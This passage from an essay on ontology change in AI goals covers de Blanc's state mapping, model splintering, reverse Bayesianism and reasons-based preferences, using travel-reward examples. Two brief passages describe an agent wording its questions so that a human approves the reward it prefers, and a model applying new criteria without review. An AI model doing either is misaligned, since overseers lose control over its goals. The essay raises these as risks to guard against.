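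The alternative is to translate the goal. De Blanc looks for a map φ from each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several old states with a probability for each. The value of a new state s is then the average value of the old states t that it maps to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

A program searches for φ together with a second map in the opposite direction, so that each model can simulate the other. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back, we should get close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should predict the same observations. The program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch.

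De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five squares. The best map from ten runs was:

| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
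| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

Only the new right end maps to the old right end, so it gets a value of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the right end. A goal of standing on square 3 of the original four would be harder, because that square is both third from the left and second from the right. In the longer corridor these are different squares, and the map gives the second from the right a value of 1 and the third from the left a value of about 0.5. This is the wrong result if the designer had counted from the left. The map depends only on how the squares connect and what the agent sees from them, so it can't reflect why the designer chose square 3.

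De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and becomes impractical when that number is large. It also doesn't cover an agent that gets new sensors or starts measuring time in different steps.

### Concepts that come apart

The square with two descriptions is a small example of what AI safety researchers call model splintering. This happens when a concept works well in one model because several features always occur together, but those features separate in a more detailed model or an unfamiliar situation.

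Happiness is a typical example. Happy people today tend to smile, say they are happy, have friends and enjoy good health. They are also living beings with a continuous memory, though this usually goes unmentioned. These features can occur separately. Someone with paralysed face muscles can be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" without being happy. It is less clear whether a person who can no longer form memories counts as happy. A dictionary editor could decide that such a person isn't truly happy with little consequence, but the same decision by an AI system with the goal of increasing happiness would leave it free to sacrifice that person's welfare.

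Adding a feature doesn't always splinter a reward. Suppose a chatbot earns a reward whenever a user clicks "I'm happy with that". A new feature for whether the user started in a good mood would help predict the clicks, but would give no reason to change what earns the reward. A feature for smiling would make it unclear whether the reward is for the click or the smile if the users who clicked were also the ones who smiled. This makes no practical difference until some users leave smiling without clicking, or bored users click at random.

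New concepts can also combine old ones. If the traveller dislikes both flights and large hire cars, a feature for emissions could replace two separate weights with one and would determine how to score an electric plane.

We can measure how much a splintered reward matters by comparing the best result under each reading with the best result under a mixture of the readings. The first example had a €200 train and a €100 flight, with a price weight of −1 per €100. The old weight can be read as a dislike of all flights or only of jets.

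| Trip | Dislikes all flights | Dislikes only jets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, €200 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Jet, €100 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Electric plane, €100 | −3 | −1 | −2 |

Without the electric plane, the train is best under both readings, so the planner can choose it without knowing which reading is right. With the plane, the best trip scores −2 under the first reading and −1 under the second, an average of −1.5 if the two are equally likely. A planner that doesn't know which reading is right can average at best −2. Asking before booking would therefore raise the traveller's score by 0.5 on average.

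When the gap is large, an agent can be cautious or ask. A cautious planner would judge each trip by its worst score and book the train. A planner that asks could find out whether the traveller minds electric planes, since the answer separates the two readings. Asking works less well once the agent can predict how people will answer different versions of a question. The same person might give opposite answers to "Would you take a zero-emission flight?" and "Would you still go through an airport?" An agent that knows this can in effect choose its own reward and get a human to approve it.

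### An agent that never changes its ontology

A simple reply is that an agent cannot abandon its ontology if its beliefs and goal both use it from the start. New evidence only changes the probabilities the agent assigns to possibilities it can already describe. If those possibilities are rich enough, the agent will find one that fits what it sees; if not, it will grow more and more confused. In both cases the goal still applies, so there is no crisis.

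The Indian buffet process partly fits this description, since its infinite table has room for every feature from the start. But the columns have no fixed meanings. When new trips arrive, the sampler can move old trips in and out of a column that a researcher has already labelled "involves a flight".

A goal can remain well defined but stop matching what its designers wanted. For example, a reward model that describes planes only as "flight" can't distinguish electric planes from others, so it will deduct 2 points for both, even if its designers only meant to penalise emissions.

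### Reverse Bayesianism

Economists and philosophers have studied a similar question about beliefs. In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence rules possibilities out and never adds any. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes that when someone becomes aware of a possibility they had never considered, the relative likelihoods of the old possibilities should stay the same.

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, write the rule in a convenient form. If the new possibilities have a total probability of δ, each old possibility s goes from p(s) to

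(1 − δ) · p(s)

Suppose a traveller thinks a coach has a 60% chance of being on time, a 30% chance of being late and a 10% chance of being cancelled. The traveller then learns that the company sometimes sends passengers by taxi instead, and gives this a 20% chance. The old probabilities become 48%, 24% and 8%. Being on time is still twice as likely as being late and six times as likely as a cancellation.

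The rule works slightly differently for new actions. Karni and Vierø define a state as a full description of what every available action would lead to. With two trips that can each be on time or late, there are four states. Adding a third possible outcome makes nine states, and the original four keep their relative likelihoods. Adding a third trip instead splits each of the original four states in two, making eight, and the combined probabilities of the pairs keep the same ratios as the original states.

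The traveller chose the 20% for the taxi, because the rule doesn't determine δ. With a δ of 5%, the old probabilities would be 57%, 28.5% and 9.5%, which satisfy the rule equally well. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a similar gap, since it doesn't determine the prior.

Chakravarty and colleagues show that the additional information needed depends on whether the results of different actions are independent. If they are, the probabilities of the new results determine everything else. Suppose a traveller believed the coach was always on time and the train was late 30% of the time, and then learns that the coach is late 20% of the time. If the delays are independent, the probability that both are late is 6%. But if snow delays both, the traveller also needs to know how strongly the delays are related.

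A discovery can also rule out an old possibility. *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) describes an injured athlete who thinks a painkiller gives a 50% chance of competing next month, and that recovery without it will take longer but is certain within a year. The athlete then discovers that the drug is highly addictive, which rules out competing next month and makes it possible that the athlete will never compete again. The revised rule preserves relative likelihoods only among the old states that remain possible. Only one does here, so the rule does not restrict the athlete's new beliefs.

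### Objections to the rule

Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that the rule fails whenever the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. In one example, you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, enter your best friend's house, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to the possibility that they are just good friends, and there is nothing irrational about that change.

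Defenders of the rule could split this into two steps, in which you first become aware of the party and then separately change your mind about the affair. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step hard to justify, because nothing further happens to prompt it. They conclude that a new possibility can change how a person understands the old ones, so there is no clear boundary between the beliefs it affects and those it doesn't. The rule "change only what you must" therefore has no general meaning.

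They also considered a narrower rule that applies only to pairs of old beliefs to which the new possibility is irrelevant. In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani (2021) uses two cases with the same structure to argue that this rule fails too.

In the first example, you are staying in a flat with Bob, a tenant, and his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a 50% chance of being the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. It seems reasonable to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely, at, say, 40% each, with 20% for the other tenant. The probability that the singer is a tenant then rises from 50% to 60%.

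In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe the tails side shows a lion. You give heads and the lion 50% each. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Treating this like the first case would keep heads and the lion equal, at 40% each, and raise tails to 60%. That is absurd for a fair coin. Heads should stay at 50%, and the lion and Stonehenge should share the rest.

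| | Old probabilities | Reasonable new probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 50%, Bob 50% | Landlord 40%, Bob 40%, other tenant 20% |
| Coin | Heads 50%, lion 50% | Heads 50%, lion 40%, Stonehenge 10% |

Both cases have the same old probabilities and add the new possibility in the same way, so no rule based only on these facts can give the right answer in both. Mahtani suggests that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they haven't consciously considered. For example, you would be astonished to find another tenant in a flat you had visited for years, but not in a communal building you had just entered.

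Others think Bayesian methods can handle these cases. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, separates the task of working out how the new set of possibilities relates to the old one from the task of assigning probabilities to the new set. On this view, Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first task before we can state a rule for the second. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism already handles growing awareness well if we treat this growth as dividing old possibilities more finely.

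### A similar rule for weights

These rules cover only how likely things are. For values, Karni and Vierø need to assume that people rank gambles over the old outcomes as they did before. The utility function for the longer list of outcomes therefore extends the old one without changing it. For the traveller, discovering electric planes would not change how good or bad any familiar trip is.

The closest equivalent for a reward model is to keep the ratios between the old weights when a feature is added. This is easier than with probabilities because weights don't have to add up to one, so the old weights can stay the same while the new feature gets its own. Even in a rubric score, where dividing by the total weight reduces each old criterion's share, the ratios between the old criteria stay the same. Like the original rule, this one doesn't determine the new feature's weight.

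Keeping old weights can also preserve a mistake. The first travel model had no flight feature, so it fitted the traveller's dislike of flying as a taste for comfort. If we add a flight feature but keep the old weights on price and comfort, the best-fitting weight for the new feature is zero, because the old weights already predict how often the traveller chooses the train over the economy flight. The model would still not learn that the traveller dislikes flying.

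Keeping the old weights when a new feature is added makes sense only if those weights were right and none of them was making up for the missing feature. The old features must also describe the same things as before. Where an old feature is a weighted sum of new ones, as "flight" is of "short flight" and "long flight", the old weight carries over exactly, but only for people who don't distinguish between short and long flights.

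Mahtani's argument has a counterpart in reward models. Two travellers might both give flights a weight of −2 and have made exactly the same choices, one because they dislike emissions and the other because they dislike airports. When electric planes arrive, the first traveller's weight for them should be 0 and the second's should stay at −2. No rule that uses only the old weights can get both right, because the right weight depends on each traveller's reasons.

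### Preferences that come from reasons

In *Where do preferences come from*, Dietrich and List (2010) present a formal model of reasons in which a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options are "motivationally salient", meaning that the person focuses on them. In the model, a weighing relation ranks combinations of properties, and a person prefers one option to another if its salient properties form a higher-ranked combination. The salient properties can change from one situation to the next, but the weighing relation stays fixed.

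Their example is a choice of cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. The weighing relation is

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > {neither}

Consider a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet.

| Salient properties | Sweet, unhealthy cake counts as | Healthy, unsweet cake counts as | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | {sweet} | {neither} | Sweet cake |
| Sweet and healthy | {sweet} | {healthy} | Healthy cake |

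When someone choosing food by sweetness alone starts to consider health, their choice reverses, but how they weigh health against sweetness hasn't changed. Similarly, a traveller who notices only speed will take the plane and may take the train after learning about emissions, though they would always have put emissions ahead of speed if someone had raised the subject.

Dietrich and List prove that two conditions guarantee a fixed weighing relation. First, a person is indifferent between options with the same salient properties. Second, when a property becomes salient, the person's preference between two options that both lack it doesn't change. The proof also assumes that whenever two sets of properties can each be salient, the properties they share can be salient by themselves.

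A stronger, optional condition is that a new property also makes no difference when both options have it. Reward models that use weighted sums always meet this condition because a shared feature cancels out, but people's preferences may not. A traveller might prefer a seat with a table to one that reclines, but choose the reclining seat when both trips are overnight. If the model gains a feature for overnight trips, no weight on that feature can reverse the preference. The model would need combined features, such as "overnight and reclines".

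Dietrich and List argue that the theory makes testable predictions once we restrict some part of it. Without such a restriction, it might seem able to explain any change of mind as a change in what is salient. But if at most three properties can be salient at once, for instance, a person can sort options into no more than eight levels of preference.

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz objects that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property salient. Suppose you choose coffee over peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which only the colour of the cup is salient predicts the same choice. The green label on low-emission trips raises the same problem. A fixed weighing relation does not guarantee that the properties it ranks are the person's real reasons.

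Dietrich and List's account also requires the weighing relation to cover properties before they become salient. They allow this to mean only that a person is disposed to choose in certain ways, much like the unconscious attitudes in Mahtani's account. An ordinary reward model has no disposition towards a feature it can't represent, so its first weight for that feature has to come from new evidence or from whoever adds the feature.

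### What it means for values to stay stable

Keeping an AI system's values stable as it gains concepts can mean different things. One is keeping its rankings the same, so that if it scored the business-class flight above the night coach last year, it still does. New concepts threaten this kind of stability most directly, and often they should change the rankings. The model without a flight feature ranked those two trips in the wrong order, and adding the feature is useful because it corrects that order. Rankings that people have confirmed deserve more protection than rankings the model only predicted, although even a confirmed choice can change when someone learns something new.

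Another is that the weighing of reasons stays the same while the rankings change, as when the person switches cakes on learning which one is healthy. Adding a feature need not change the weighing if the old weights were accurate and the new feature is separate from the old ones. The weighing is at risk when an old concept splits, as "flight" did, or when the model refits all its weights after each addition. In the refitted travel model, the weight on comfort falls from 0.5 to 0. This corrects a mistake, because the traveller never cared about comfort. An observer who sees only the weights can't tell such a correction from a drift away from what the person wants.

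A third possibility is that people keep the authority to decide what goes on the list. The list can grow without taking this authority away. In the robot experiments, for example, a person taught each new feature by hand. People could even use their authority to change their own rankings and reasons. They lose it when a language model writes and applies new criteria without review, or when an agent words its questions to get the answers it expects. They can lose it even if every old ranking survives, because the new criteria may affect only outcomes nobody has judged before.

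Of the three, unchanged rankings are the easiest to check but the least desirable as a strict requirement. A changed ranking is more useful as a reason for review. When there are too many new criteria to review one by one, developers could rescore past comparisons after each addition and send a person any whose ranking changes. That person would decide, for example, whether the electric plane deserves its penalty. This check would miss additions that matter only for new kinds of outcome, so developers would also need to look for new outcomes on which the plausible readings of an old feature differ.
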